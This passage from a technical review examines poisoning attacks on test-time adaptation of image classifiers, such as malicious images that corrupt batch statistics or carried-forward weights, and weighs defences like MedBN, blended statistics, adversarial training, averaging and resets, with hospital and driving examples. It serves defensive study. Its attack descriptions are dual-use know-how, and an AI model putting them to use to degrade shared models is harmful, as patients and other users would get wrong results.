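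The Feature Collapse Attack uses this structure to measure its effect on the benign images. It favours malicious images that make the adapted model scatter the benign features and weaken the separation between clusters. When the clusters overlap, some benign images fall closer to the wrong class, and the model misclassifies them. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which images those will be.

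Neural collapse explains why the clusters are a useful target, but most of the damage comes from moving benign features away from where they were before the update. When Rifat and colleagues used only this part of their attack, the error rate on CIFAR-10-C rose from 20.0% to 34.3%. The part that uses distance from the class centres raised it only to 21.2%. Together they raised it to 37.9%, and adding a third part brought it to 38.9%.

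An attack without labels can beat the original attack, which has them. This may be because the original attack tries to raise the model's total loss, and the loss on an image can keep rising after the model has misclassified it. Raising it further produces no new errors. Whatever the reason, extra information cannot weaken an attacker who uses it well, so the original attacker could have done more damage. The published success rates are therefore better read as examples of what attackers have achieved than as upper limits.

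It is less clear why the original attack fails so badly with predicted labels. Rifat and colleagues attribute this to errors in those labels, which distribution shift makes more common. But the adapting model was right on about 80% of the CIFAR-10-C images, so most of the predicted labels were presumably correct, and the attack still lost nearly all its effect. On ImageNet-C the model was right on only about 56% of images, yet the attack kept more of its effect. If label errors were the only cause, the attack should have lost more of its effect on ImageNet-C. Operators should therefore not rely on the absence of labels for protection, even against the original attack.

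Rifat and colleagues found that their attack without labels became slightly less effective, relative to the version with correct labels, as the number of classes grew. They suggest that this is because neural collapse is less complete when there are many classes. If they are right, a diagnostic model with two or three classes could be comparatively vulnerable to the attack without labels. However, their experiments measured whole-image classification and included no medical images, so the effect on how accurately a model outlines a tumour is unknown.

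## How poisoning persists and what a realistic attacker achieves

If an adapting model carries its updated weights forward, malicious images can cause errors for people whose images arrive much later. The harm an outsider could do this way depends heavily on the adaptation method. In one broad comparison, Tent's error rate rose from 20% to 74% under attack, while CoTTA's rose by less than two percentage points. A later, much simpler attack did far more damage to another method that had done well in that comparison.

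### How damage outlasts its batch

A malicious image disturbs batch statistics only while it is in the batch, because each layer recalculates them from the next one.

A weight update lasts longer. Suppose a malicious batch makes Tent lower the learned shift b in one channel from 0 to −0.2. Every later image gets a value 0.2 too low in that channel, whoever submitted it, until further updates change b. Benign images tend to move the weights back towards useful values if most of the model's predictions are still right. But if the damage has made many predictions wrong, the model trains on its own mistakes and may get worse without any more malicious images.

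Some methods carry the statistics forward too. One of them, DUA, keeps running averages and mixes in a little of each new image:

running mean ← (1 − w) × running mean + w × mean of the new image.

Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, used settings in which w starts at about 0.1 and falls towards 0.005. The first image after deployment therefore supplies about 10% of the running mean, while one that arrives hundreds of images later supplies only 0.5%. Once w has levelled off, halving a disturbance takes about 138 benign images.

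### Poisoning a newly deployed model

Cong and colleagues studied indiscriminate attacks by someone who knows which adaptation method the operator uses and has images broadly similar to the training data. The attacker trains a stand-in model on these images, but doesn't know the deployed model's architecture or weights and never sees its outputs or other users' images.

The attacks targeted DUA, Tent, RPL and test-time training. RPL resembles Tent but uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. Test-time training gives the network a second task, predicting how far an image has been rotated, and updates most of the network by training it on that task with each new image.

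Cong and colleagues measured the damage on 1,000 separate benign images. Tent normalised these images with their own statistics, so any loss of accuracy must have come from the weights it had carried forward.

In the most striking result, ten malicious images cut DUA's accuracy on undamaged CIFAR-100 pictures from 76.2% to 41.8%. (The paper's introduction attributes this drop to test-time training, but its detailed results show that it was DUA's.) The attacker didn't need the stand-in model for this attack, because the malicious images were just very noisy. A faulty sensor might therefore have a similar effect.

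Test-time training was also easy to damage. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, its accuracy fell from about 63% to 31% after 50 malicious images and to 27% after 100. This network used group normalisation, so the images shared no statistics. Replacing batch normalisation therefore doesn't protect a model that keeps updating its weights.

Tent and RPL lost less accuracy. After 40 malicious batches of 200 images each, Tent's accuracy in fog had dropped by 12.5 points and RPL's by 7.7. In one test on low-contrast images, the attack reduced RPL's accuracy from 81.3% to 68.7%, but the frozen model scored only 24.9% on the same kind of image.

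In all these tests, the malicious images reached a newly deployed model before any benign ones. This order favours the attacker, especially against DUA, which gives early images the most weight. Twenty malicious images cut DUA's accuracy on blurred pictures from 58.1% to 52.7% when they came first, but only from 67.0% to 66.3% when they followed 500 benign images.

Cong and colleagues also mixed malicious and benign inputs. When about a fifth of Tent's inputs were malicious, its accuracy fell by 2.9 points on undamaged pictures and 11.6 points on low-contrast ones, so the attack doesn't depend entirely on the malicious inputs coming first.

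### Recovery after an attack

The same experiments measured how quickly benign images repair the damage. The table shows the accuracy of test-time training on blurred pictures:

| Benign images received | After no malicious images | After 100 malicious images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.9% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| 500 | 66.1% | 57.4% |
| 2,000 | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| 5,000 | 71.4% | 71.5% |

The model recovered completely, but undoing the effect of 100 malicious images took more than 500 benign ones. At a clinic that processes 50 scans a day, recovery would take at least ten days, and every patient during that time would get a less reliable result.

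Cong and colleagues describe recovery from their attacks as inevitable, but their results for Tent are less clear. After 40 malicious batches, Tent's accuracy was 11.5 points below that of a model that had received only benign images. After 40 more batches, all benign, it was still 8 points below (60.9% compared with 68.9%).

In *R.I.P*, by contrast, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) consider a collapsed model beyond recovery unless the operator restores its original weights. The two views are compatible because Cong and colleagues' attacks left the models inaccurate but still able to learn from benign images. An operator can't easily tell which state a model is in without labelled images.

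### A stricter test of the attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies assumed too powerful an attacker. Wu and colleagues' attacker knows the current weights and sees other users' images, both of which a cloud service would normally keep private. Su and colleagues also object that Cong and colleagues' attacker submits a long run of images before anyone else uses the model, which an outsider usually can't do.

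Their own attacker knows the architecture and initial weights but sees only the model's answers to his or her own images, and uses them to keep an imitation of the adapting model up to date. Malicious batches arrive between other users' batches, so they have to do harm mainly by changing the model's weights.

Su and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on the most severely damaged pictures, with half of all images malicious. They call their measure the attack success rate, but it is the ordinary error rate on benign images. The table gives each method's highest error rate on CIFAR-10-C under any of the attacks they tried, first with the malicious batches spread evenly and then with them concentrated in a short period:

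| Method | No attack | Evenly spread attacks | Concentrated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.6% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 74.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 72.4% | 73.7% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 20.9% |

The frozen model can't be poisoned, so its two figures presumably differ only because the two arrangements use slightly different benign images. Without an attack, all seven methods have less than half the frozen model's error rate. Under attack, Tent and RPL become far worse than the frozen model and EATA becomes slightly worse, while the other four remain better.

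On ImageNet-C, the strongest evenly spread attack raised Tent's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, which was still below the frozen model's 82.1%. This is weak reassurance, because a model with either of the latter two error rates is of little use. However, a large rise in errors does not by itself show that an operator should have left the model frozen.

With no attacker present, Tent's error rate on CIFAR-100-C was 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for the frozen model. An operator who sees Tent's accuracy fall on data like this therefore can't conclude that someone is attacking it. Tent's high error rate was likely caused by the feedback loop that also made it fail in Wang and colleagues' long run on the same benchmark. The strongest attack raised the error rate to 92.1%, but one of the weaker attacks lowered it to 33.9%, perhaps because its malicious images interrupted the feedback loop.

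### Why some methods resist

Malicious images can harm a model that minimises entropy. Images that leave the model very uncertain cause large weight updates, while images it confidently misreads cause updates that reinforce the mistake. The first attack did the most damage to Tent, which learns from every image. EATA ignores uncertain images, so its error rate rose to only 29.7% under that attack. Images it confidently misread passed its filter and raised its error rate to 45.2%.

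To find out what protects the other methods, Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation and added one component at a time. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10-C:

| Components | Attack with confident mistakes | Attack with uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation alone | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Plus a filter for uncertain images | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Plus agreement between altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
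| Plus a slowly averaged model | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The altered copies probably help because cropping a malicious image or changing its colours often removes its effect. Slow averaging limits the influence of any one bad batch. CoTTA uses both. ROID mixes some of the original model back in after every update, which limits how far an attacker can move the adapted model.

CoTTA's resistance has limits. On ImageNet-C, a concentrated attack raised its error rate from 62.5% to 72.4%. This older, general-purpose attack had barely affected CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C. Sójka and colleagues also saw an averaged teacher fail over a long run without any attack, so an attack that has almost no effect in a short test might succeed if it continues for longer.

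### Whether the risk was overstated

Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the danger. Under their rules, Wu and colleagues' attack raised Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C only from 19.7% to 26.0%, and CoTTA's from 16.5% to 17.7%. Cong and colleagues' attack raised Tent's error rate to 33.8%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier attacks. Wu and colleagues designed their attack to disturb the statistics of a batch that contains the victim's image, and it can't do that when malicious and benign images arrive in separate batches. The result shows that the earlier success rates don't carry over to separate batches, but sharing a batch with an attacker could still be dangerous.

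There is a better argument that the risk is overstated, which also applies to Su and colleagues' own results. Their attacker supplies half of all images and may change each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range, nearly five times the limit in Nguyen and Nguyen's tests. Few users of a busy service could supply half its images. With smaller shares, the strongest attack on each method had these effects:

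| Malicious share of images | Tent's error rate | EATA's error rate | SAR's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.2% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 62.2% | 28.3% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 73.9% | 45.2% | 26.8% |

At 10%, EATA and SAR lose little, but Tent's error rate still nearly doubles from its usual 20.7%.

The attacker also receives the model's probability for every class, which is more than many services need to reveal. These probabilities help the attacker a great deal against EATA. An attacker who used only the initial weights raised EATA's error rate to 23.8%, compared with 45.2% for the attacker who also used the probabilities and 52.3% for one who knew the exact current weights. Against Tent, the initial weights alone were enough to raise the error rate to 63.0%, so keeping the current weights secret is poor protection for Tent.

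Other evidence suggests the opposite, that published attacks understate what an attacker could achieve. Researchers test a fixed list of attacks, and a method that withstands all of them may fail against a new one. Nguyen and Nguyen's targeted attack, which works within a batch, succeeded in about 13% of attempts against CoTTA. Blurring, cropping or flipping the malicious images raised this to about 41%, even though the attack was not tailored to CoTTA's averaging.

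Hoang and colleagues tested a much less capable attacker, who knows nothing about the model and doesn't alter any images. The attacker needs only labelled images, and keeps resubmitting those from one class that the model has misclassified. Many adaptation methods train on randomly altered copies of each image, which spreads every mistake to similar images. Over 500 batches, the model gradually assigns more of the victim class's images to neighbouring classes.

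This attack did considerable damage to ROID, which had resisted everything in Su and colleagues' tests. The figures are average error rates across classes on CIFAR-100-C:

| Method | No attack | Resubmitted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| ROID | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| EATA | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| CoTTA | 42.6% | 43.8% |

The attack made ROID and EATA worse than the frozen model. CoTTA hardly changed, but even without an attack it was worse than the frozen model. The damage was much smaller on ImageNet-C, where error rates rose by 0 to 7 percentage points across the seven methods tested.

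Hoang and colleagues concede that their attacker has to occupy the stream for a long time, which is one of the advantages that Su and colleagues consider unrealistic. But the attack requires no technical skill, and ordinary users could cause the same problem by accident. A clinic that repeatedly reruns a scan because the result looks wrong would be resubmitting an input the model misclassified, although one clinic is unlikely to do this often enough to cause a collapse.

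The earlier success rates probably overstate what an ordinary user of a shared service could achieve. Still, ROID's results show that a low error rate under known attacks is not a guarantee. The share of a model's inputs that one person can supply seems a better guide to the danger than the method's performance in any single study. None of these studies estimates how often anyone would attempt such an attack.

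### Poisoning through shared updates

A hospital that runs its own server may have no outside users to worry about. That changes if several hospitals combine their adapted models to learn from each other's patients without exchanging scans. In this form of federated learning, each hospital adapts a copy of a shared model to its own images and sends the weight changes to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back to every hospital.

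*FedPoisonTTP* adapts Su and colleagues' attacks to this setting. The attacker sees the common model but not the other participants' images or individual updates. In the main tests, five of ten participants were malicious and half of the images in each of their batches were poisoned, so a quarter of all images were malicious. The table gives the accuracy of the honest participants when the server used ordinary averaging, and when participants adapted separately:

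| Benchmark and method | Sharing, no attack | No sharing, attack | Sharing, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 81.2% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 81.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Tent | 68.1% | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | 65.9% | 61.7% | 50.7% |

Three other ways of combining the updates gave almost the same results. On CIFAR-100-C, the frozen model scored 53.2%. The attack left CoTTA less accurate than the frozen model and Tent only two points more accurate.

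CoTTA appears to suffer more than Tent, the reverse of what Su and colleagues found. *FedPoisonTTP* attributes this to the larger number of weights that CoTTA updates. However, honest participants using CoTTA also lost accuracy when nobody shared anything. No malicious image or update could have reached them in that case, so something other than poisoning must have caused that part of the loss. Comparing the last two columns gives a fairer estimate of the harm from sharing, which is 3.0 points for Tent and 3.6 for CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C, and 12.0 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100-C. The two methods are about equally vulnerable by this measure, so CoTTA's slow averaging gave it no clear advantage here.

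An attack in which half the participants are malicious is an extreme case. The paper describes an attacker who controls a single participant and states that even one can cause a noticeable loss, but its detailed results are for five malicious participants. Among a few hospitals that know each other, one compromised computer seems far more likely than five. In a large fleet of cars, an attacker might more easily compromise many participants, but they would probably still be a small share of the fleet.

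## Defences and the accuracy they cost

Most defences for adapting models make attacks harder without ruling them out. The exception is isolation, which prevents one user's input from affecting another user's result but gives up much of the accuracy that adaptation can recover. A malicious image can affect other users' results through the normalisation statistics of a shared batch or through the weight updates that follow. Most of the defences below address mainly one of these routes, so a defence that works well for one adaptation method may do nothing for another.

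### Blending batch statistics with training statistics

An attacker who can only submit images can't change the statistics that a model stored during training. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed mixing them with those of the current batch:

mean used = τ × training mean + (1 − τ) × batch mean

variance used = τ × training variance + (1 − τ) × batch variance

With τ = 0 the layer uses only the batch's statistics, and with τ = 1 it uses only those from training. (One sentence in the paper gives these end points the other way round, but its formula and its appendix both support this reading.)

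If malicious images raise the batch mean by some amount, the blended mean rises by only 1 − τ times that amount. At τ = 0.6, the attacker has to move the batch mean 2.5 times as far for the same effect. Blending also weakens the useful correction. In the earlier example of a brighter scanner, the middle image had a normalised value of 2 with the training statistics and 0 with the batch's own. Blending with τ = 0.6 gives 0.93, so almost half the shift remains.

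Accuracy on damaged photographs fell less than this example suggests. Wu and colleagues found that it generally peaked near τ = 0.5, usually about two points above the accuracy with batch statistics alone, and dropped sharply only above 0.7. Some blending may therefore not reduce accuracy, perhaps because the training statistics stabilize the noisy batch estimate. But the researchers tuned τ on images with known labels, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to choose without information about the new conditions.

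The attack mainly disturbed the last few of the network's 53 normalisation layers, so the researchers also tried using only training statistics in those layers and blended statistics in the rest.

On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images in a batch of 200, blending and the layer-wise change together cut the targeted attack's success rate from 100% to about 50%, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Most of that reduction seems to have come from the layer-wise change, which lowered the success rate by about 40 points when it covered the last eight layers. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, with 40 malicious images, blending lowered the success rate by about 30 points and the layer-wise change lowered it by another 15.

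The protection weakens as the attacker submits more images. With 40 malicious images on ImageNet-C, the two changes lowered the attack's success rate by only about 20%, even when the last 16 layers used training statistics.

Park and colleagues independently tested the combined defence on the most severely damaged images. It reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 84% to 34% on CIFAR-10-C and from 98% to 32% on ImageNet-C. These results look better than Wu and colleagues' original ones, but the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 500, so it was probably weaker.

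The defence did much less against indiscriminate attacks. On ImageNet-C, the error rate under attack fell only from 81.5% to 77.3%. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, it rose from 37.3% without the defence to 43.0% with it. Training statistics probably fit heavily damaged images so poorly that the defence caused more errors than the attack did.

Rifat and colleagues tested blending against their own label-free attack on CIFAR-10-C. For a model that updates only its statistics, giving the training statistics a weight of 0.8 reduced the error rate under attack from 38.9% to 34.2%, which left about three-quarters of the added error. The comparison doesn't include the blended model's error rate without an attack, so some of the remaining error may come from the heavy blending instead. The best weight also differed between adaptation methods.

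Setting τ to 1 while still updating the weights doesn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues ran their adaptation methods with only training statistics, accuracy fell by roughly 15% to 50%, which eliminated the benefit of adapting.

### Replacing the mean with a median

Park and colleagues proposed MedBN, which centres each channel on the median of its values instead of the mean. They justify this with a proof that an attacker who controls fewer than half of the values can move the median, unlike the mean, only by a limited amount.

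When more than half of the values are benign, the median stays within their range, however extreme the malicious values are. At most half of all the values can be below the median, so it cannot be above every benign value. For the same reason, it cannot be below every benign value.

Under this guarantee, the attacker can still push the median anywhere within the benign range, which may be wide. The theorem also doesn't cover the variance. MedBN computes the variance as the mean squared distance from the median, so one extreme value can make it as large as the attacker likes.

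In the earlier example, nine benign values (three each of −1, 0 and 1) share a channel with one malicious value of 10. The median is still 0, but the mean squared distance from it is (6 + 100)/10 = 10.6. A benign value of 1 becomes 1/√10.6 = 0.31, compared with 1.22 before the attack. The next table adds a stricter version of MedBN, which also uses a median to measure the spread, and blending, assuming that the training statistics match the benign values.

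| How the layer normalises | −1 becomes | 0 becomes | 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, no attack | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Mean and variance, attacked | −0.65 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Blended statistics (τ = 0.6), attacked | −0.68 | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| MedBN, attacked | −0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Median for centre and spread, attacked | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With MedBN, the benign values keep their signs, so the feature still passes through a later step that sets negative values to zero, but at a quarter of its strength. A malicious value of 100 would reduce it to 0.03.

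The stricter version divides by the median distance from the centre. In this example that distance is 1 with or without the malicious value, so the attack changes nothing. Park and colleagues tested this version and rejected it because it lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. The table shows results for models that update only their statistics. A fifth of each batch was malicious on the CIFAR benchmarks and a tenth on ImageNet-C.

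| Benchmark | Normalisation | Error, no attack | Targeted attack success | Error, indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Mean | 14.9% | 83.9% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | MedBN | 15.2% | 19.2% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Median for centre and spread | 18.4% | 2.9% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Mean | 40.1% | 91.8% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | MedBN | 40.8% | 2.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Median for centre and spread | 46.1% | 0.1% | 53.4% |
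| ImageNet-C | Mean | 66.6% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-C | MedBN | 69.6% | 0.4% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet-C | Median for centre and spread | 85.1% | 0.3% | 85.0% |

The stricter version made the model so inaccurate on ImageNet-C that the attack could hardly make it worse. Without an attack, its error rate was even higher than the 82% that Su and colleagues measured for a frozen network of the same type. This is probably because the network learned its scales and shifts with ordinary variances, and the median distance puts every value on a different scale.

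On normal batches, MedBN itself raises error slightly on the CIFAR benchmarks and by 2.9 points on ImageNet-C. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On ImageNet-C, MedBN removes 11.7 points of error from each batch under this indiscriminate attack, so an operator who cares only about average error benefits only if more than a fifth of all batches are attacked. On CIFAR-10-C, the threshold is about 3%. This calculation ignores targeted attacks, which may seriously harm one person while barely changing the average.

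MedBN also worked in the street-scene test, where one image in each batch of three was malicious. It cut the success rate of the attack on a chosen pixel from 69% to zero. Under the indiscriminate attack, the mean intersection over union on benign images was 21.6% with MedBN and 17.1% without it. When there was no attack, MedBN lowered the mean intersection over union from 25.4% to 24.2%.

The protection weakens when more of the batch is malicious or the batch is smaller. On CIFAR-10-C, the targeted attack succeeded in 38% of attempts when 40% of the batch was malicious. When 20% was malicious, its success rate rose from 19% in batches of 200 to 29% in batches of 16. On CIFAR-100-C, the same change in batch size raised the success rate from 3% to 13%. A system that collects only a few frames or scans at a time would therefore get less protection than the main results suggest.

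Rifat and colleagues object that MedBN only makes malicious images harder to compute. An attack algorithm improves its images step by step, using gradients that show how a small change to each image would affect the result. A median depends on only one or two values at a time, so small changes to the others don't affect it, and the gradient is of little use to the attacker. An attacker can avoid this by preparing the images against a copy of the model with ordinary batch normalisation and then submitting them to the model with MedBN. When Rifat and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10-C, they found that MedBN did little to prevent the rise in errors.

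Park and colleagues tested an attack designed to counter their defence, which also kept the median of the malicious values close to that of the benign ones. Its success rate against Tent with MedBN was 7.5%, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary attack. The extra requirement evidently hindered the attacker, so this test is weak evidence of how MedBN would perform against a better-designed attack. The attack also did not specifically target the variance, where MedBN is weakest.

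MedBN's benefit against targeted attacks is large and appears on all three benchmarks, but Rifat and colleagues did not try their workaround on a targeted attack. MedBN is not a reliable defence against indiscriminate attacks. It also doesn't apply to networks that use group or layer normalisation, and it doesn't stop malicious images from influencing the weight updates.

### Starting from an adversarially trained model

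A developer can also prepare the model before release through adversarial training, in which the model learns from correctly labelled images that an algorithm has altered to fool it. Wu and colleagues reasoned that these images also disturb the normalisation statistics during training, so the model should learn to tolerate the disturbance.

They tested two adversarially trained networks that other researchers had published. With 8 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C was about 80% lower than with a standard network. With 32 malicious images, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. When they also used blended statistics, the success rate with 20 malicious images fell to about 20%.

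Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images, but adaptation can recover some of the loss. On undamaged CIFAR-10 images, a standard Wide ResNet scored 94.8%, while three adversarially trained ones scored 87% to 88%. The best adaptation method raised one of them to 93.1%. Without adaptation, the adversarially trained networks were about ten points less accurate than the standard one on ImageNet-C, but with it they were about equally accurate.

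Rifat and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100-C. The table gives error rates for models that update only their statistics, including a network trained with AugMix. AugMix mixes altered versions of each training image to prepare a network for damaged images in general, rather than for attacks.

| Network and condition | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attack | 17.1% | 31.3% |
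| Adversarially trained, no attack | 19.2% | 42.0% |
| Adversarially trained, attack of the kind used in training | 21.4% | 43.0% |
| Adversarially trained, attack of another kind | 23.5% | 46.4% |
| AugMix, no attack | 15.4% | 29.3% |
| AugMix, attack | 24.3% | 36.4% |

On CIFAR-100-C, adversarial training made the attack almost harmless but raised the error rate on benign images by 10.8 percentage points. The AugMix network made fewer errors under attack than the adversarially trained network did without one, so an operator who cares about average accuracy would be better off with AugMix on this benchmark, even though it is more vulnerable to the attack.

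The results on CIFAR-10-C were different. Without an attack, the adversarially trained network was about two points worse than the standard one, but with Tent it was slightly better (16.2% error compared with 17.0%). It also did better than the AugMix network under attack. Adversarial training may therefore reduce accuracy more when there are more classes, in which case diagnostic models with only two or three would lose less. This comparison can't establish that, because it covers only two benchmarks and uses different published networks.

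Of the table's two attacks on the adversarially trained network, one limits the change to each pixel, as the training did, and the other limits the total change to the image. Adversarial training protected the network less against the second attack, so the protection depends partly on the developer correctly guessing what the attacker will do.

Test-time adaptation appeals to operators who can't retrain the model, often because the training data is private or the computation is expensive. Park and colleagues point out that adversarial training is hard for these operators because it requires both the data and extra computation. Researchers can download adversarially trained networks for ordinary photographs, but a hospital would need one trained on scans like its own.

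### Filtering suspicious images

Several adaptation methods already ignore some images to stay stable, and the same filters might exclude an attacker's images. But a filter like EATA's can't undo the damage to a shared batch, because it decides which images contribute to the weight update after the whole batch has passed through the network. By then, the malicious images have already affected the normalisation statistics.

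Wu and colleagues confirmed this by attacking ETA, which is EATA without its penalty against forgetting. On CIFAR-10-C, the targeted attack with 40 malicious images succeeded in 90% of attempts against ETA and 84% against Tent. On ImageNet-C, the attack with 5 malicious images succeeded less often against ETA (41%) than against Tent (76%), but with 20 it succeeded almost every time against both.

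A filter can in principle protect the weights if it catches the malicious images. Park and colleagues tested two kinds, one that rejects images with high-entropy predictions and one that rejects images with low-confidence predictions. With both, malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained. The model gave confident predictions for most of the malicious images, so they looked like the reliable examples the filters are meant to keep. Rifat and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own attack, although neither study had designed its images to pass a filter.

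A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. Su and colleagues tested a filter with an entropy limit of 0.05 × ln C, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 0.115 nats, so an image passes only if the model gives its top class a probability of at least 97.5%. Images that the model confidently misclassified still passed and left it slightly less accurate than the frozen model.

SAR's search for weights that tolerate small changes has a similar weakness. It protects against images that would cause large, erratic updates, but both Park and colleagues and Rifat and colleagues found that many malicious images produce small updates. SAR is therefore unlikely to treat them differently from benign images.

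The two groups report different results for SoTTA, which combines a confidence filter with the kind of search SAR uses. Park and colleagues found that targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 21% of the time against SoTTA, compared with 84% against a model that only replaces its normalisation statistics. They attribute the difference to a third component, a running average of those statistics that starts from the training values. Rifat and colleagues mention only the filter and the search when they describe SoTTA, and in their tests it gave almost no protection, with an error rate under attack of 38.4% compared with 38.9% for replacing the statistics alone. If their version lacked the running average, that would explain the different results and suggest that the averaging provided the protection, not the filter.

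### Averaging, restoration and resets

In the tests by Su and colleagues, slow averaging and altered copies protected the weights better than filters did. However, CoTTA's teacher may have to process 32 extra copies of an image. Averaging adds no noticeable time but makes the weights slow to adapt. If a student moved to new weights at once and stayed there, a teacher with α = 0.999 would need 693 updates to get halfway. At ten updates a second, that takes more than a minute, which is longer than many drives through a tunnel. Normalisation statistics taken from the current batch still adjust immediately.

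CoTTA restores a random 1% of the weights to their original values after each update. Unless later batches change it again, a changed weight has an even chance of remaining after 69 updates and about a 1% chance after 460. This limits how long a single malicious batch can affect the student model, but useful changes disappear at the same rate, so the model has to keep relearning them.

Su and colleagues tested restoration on CIFAR-10-C, both by itself and with the other protections:

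| Protection | Attack with confident mistakes | Attack with uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| Filter, altered copies and averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these with restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |

Restoration helps a model that has no other protection, but adding it to the full set of defences made the results very slightly worse. It might still help in a longer attack, where averaging alone could fail.

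A reset restores every weight at once, which removes all the damage stored in the model. An operator can schedule resets without first detecting an attack. Rifat and colleagues note that frequent resets would defeat Cong and colleagues' attack, which builds up damage over many consecutive batches. An attack within a single batch would still work, because the malicious images do their damage before the next reset.

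The accuracy lost by resetting a model depends on how much it had learned. In Niu and colleagues' fog test, resetting after every batch erased the benefit of Tent's weight updates. Resetting once a day would keep more of the gain but could leave a whole day's patients exposed. P²-TTA's more selective check discards an update if it worsens the previous driving plan. But the check needs the car's observed position as feedback, and a hospital has nothing comparable within seconds of a scan.

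Rifat and colleagues conclude that existing defences are largely ineffective. That is fair for the filters and normalisation changes they tested, but they did not test slow averaging or altered copies. Su and colleagues were more optimistic because those two defences worked well in their experiments, where malicious and benign images arrived in separate batches. Averaging the weights does not protect a layer that takes its statistics from a batch containing malicious images, so a system with shared batches and lasting updates would need to protect both the weights and the statistics. Combining MedBN with an averaged teacher would be an obvious way to try this, but neither Park and colleagues nor Su and colleagues did so.

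### Isolating users from one another

Single-case adaptation and test-time augmentation of a frozen model prevent users from influencing each other's results. Neither calculation uses other people's inputs, so the protection holds however much an attacker knows and however many images they submit. None of the other defences here has such a guarantee. MedBN's theorem limits how far a median can move, which doesn't by itself limit the number of wrong answers.

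The guarantee holds only if the software resets everything, including running averages and any memory that the update procedure keeps. An operator can check this without labels by processing a scan, then a few hundred very different ones, then the first scan again. With the random seed and hardware settings fixed, the two results for the first scan should be identical, and a difference too large to be explained by rounding means that something carried over.

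Isolation does not protect a person whose own input an attacker has altered. Single-case adaptation might even make such an attack easier in a medical scan. If the method computes statistics or weight updates over the whole scan, altering one part could change how the model outlines a tumour elsewhere. Averaging over flipped and resized views may defeat a careless alteration, but an attacker who knows which views the model uses can design one that still works.

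The loss of accuracy can be large, because the model can't carry what it learns from one input to the next. On foggy photographs, the single-image method MEMO recovered much less accuracy than Tent. Huang's heart MRI test with 28 views showed that the comparison is less one-sided for medical scans. A hospital often has time for 28 predictions per image, but a car with a tenth of a second per frame probably doesn't.

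A less strict form of isolation gives each hospital its own adapting copy of the model. The copies need little storage if the method changes only the normalisation layers, as Tent does. If the copies don't share updates, an outsider's images can no longer affect the hospital's results. Images from a compromised scanner or account inside the hospital still could. A hospital with few patients would also have less data to adapt to.

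### Protection, cost and remaining gaps

None of the attack tests above used medical scans, and only MedBN's included street scenes. The last column lists other gaps.

| Defence | Protection | Cost | Untested or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended statistics, with training statistics in the last layers | Cut targeted success on ImageNet-C from 100% to about 50%; weak against indiscriminate attacks | Little accuracy if τ is well chosen; almost no computing time | How to choose τ without labels |
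| MedBN | Cut targeted success to between 0.4% and 19%; disputed for indiscriminate attacks | 0.3 to 2.9 points of error; a median takes longer to compute than a mean | Targeted attacks prepared against ordinary batch normalisation; use with an averaged teacher |
| Adversarial training | Strong against a few malicious images, weaker against many | From almost nothing to 10.8 points of error; retraining with the original data | Whether the cost is smaller with few classes |
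| Entropy or confidence filter | Helps against uncertain images; misses confident mistakes and doesn't protect shared statistics | Very little computing time; discards some useful images | Attacks designed specifically to pass the filter |
| Altered copies and slow averaging | Kept error near 20% when half of all images were malicious | Up to 32 extra predictions per image; slower adaptation | Very long attacks |
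| Restoration and resets | Limit how long damage lasts | Erase useful learning as well | The best interval between resets under attack |
| Single-case adaptation | Removes all influence between users | Smaller accuracy gains on photographs; many computations per input | Whether altering part of a scan changes the result elsewhere in it |
| Frozen model with several views | Removes all influence between users | One prediction per view; can't learn new conditions | Alterations designed to survive every view |

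## Reviewed updates as the alternative to live adaptation

Reviewed updates let people test a change before it affects anyone. The released model stays frozen between versions, so one user's input can't affect another's result. But users wait longer for improvements, and a mistake or attack that gets through the review reaches everyone who installs the new version.

### From new data to a released version

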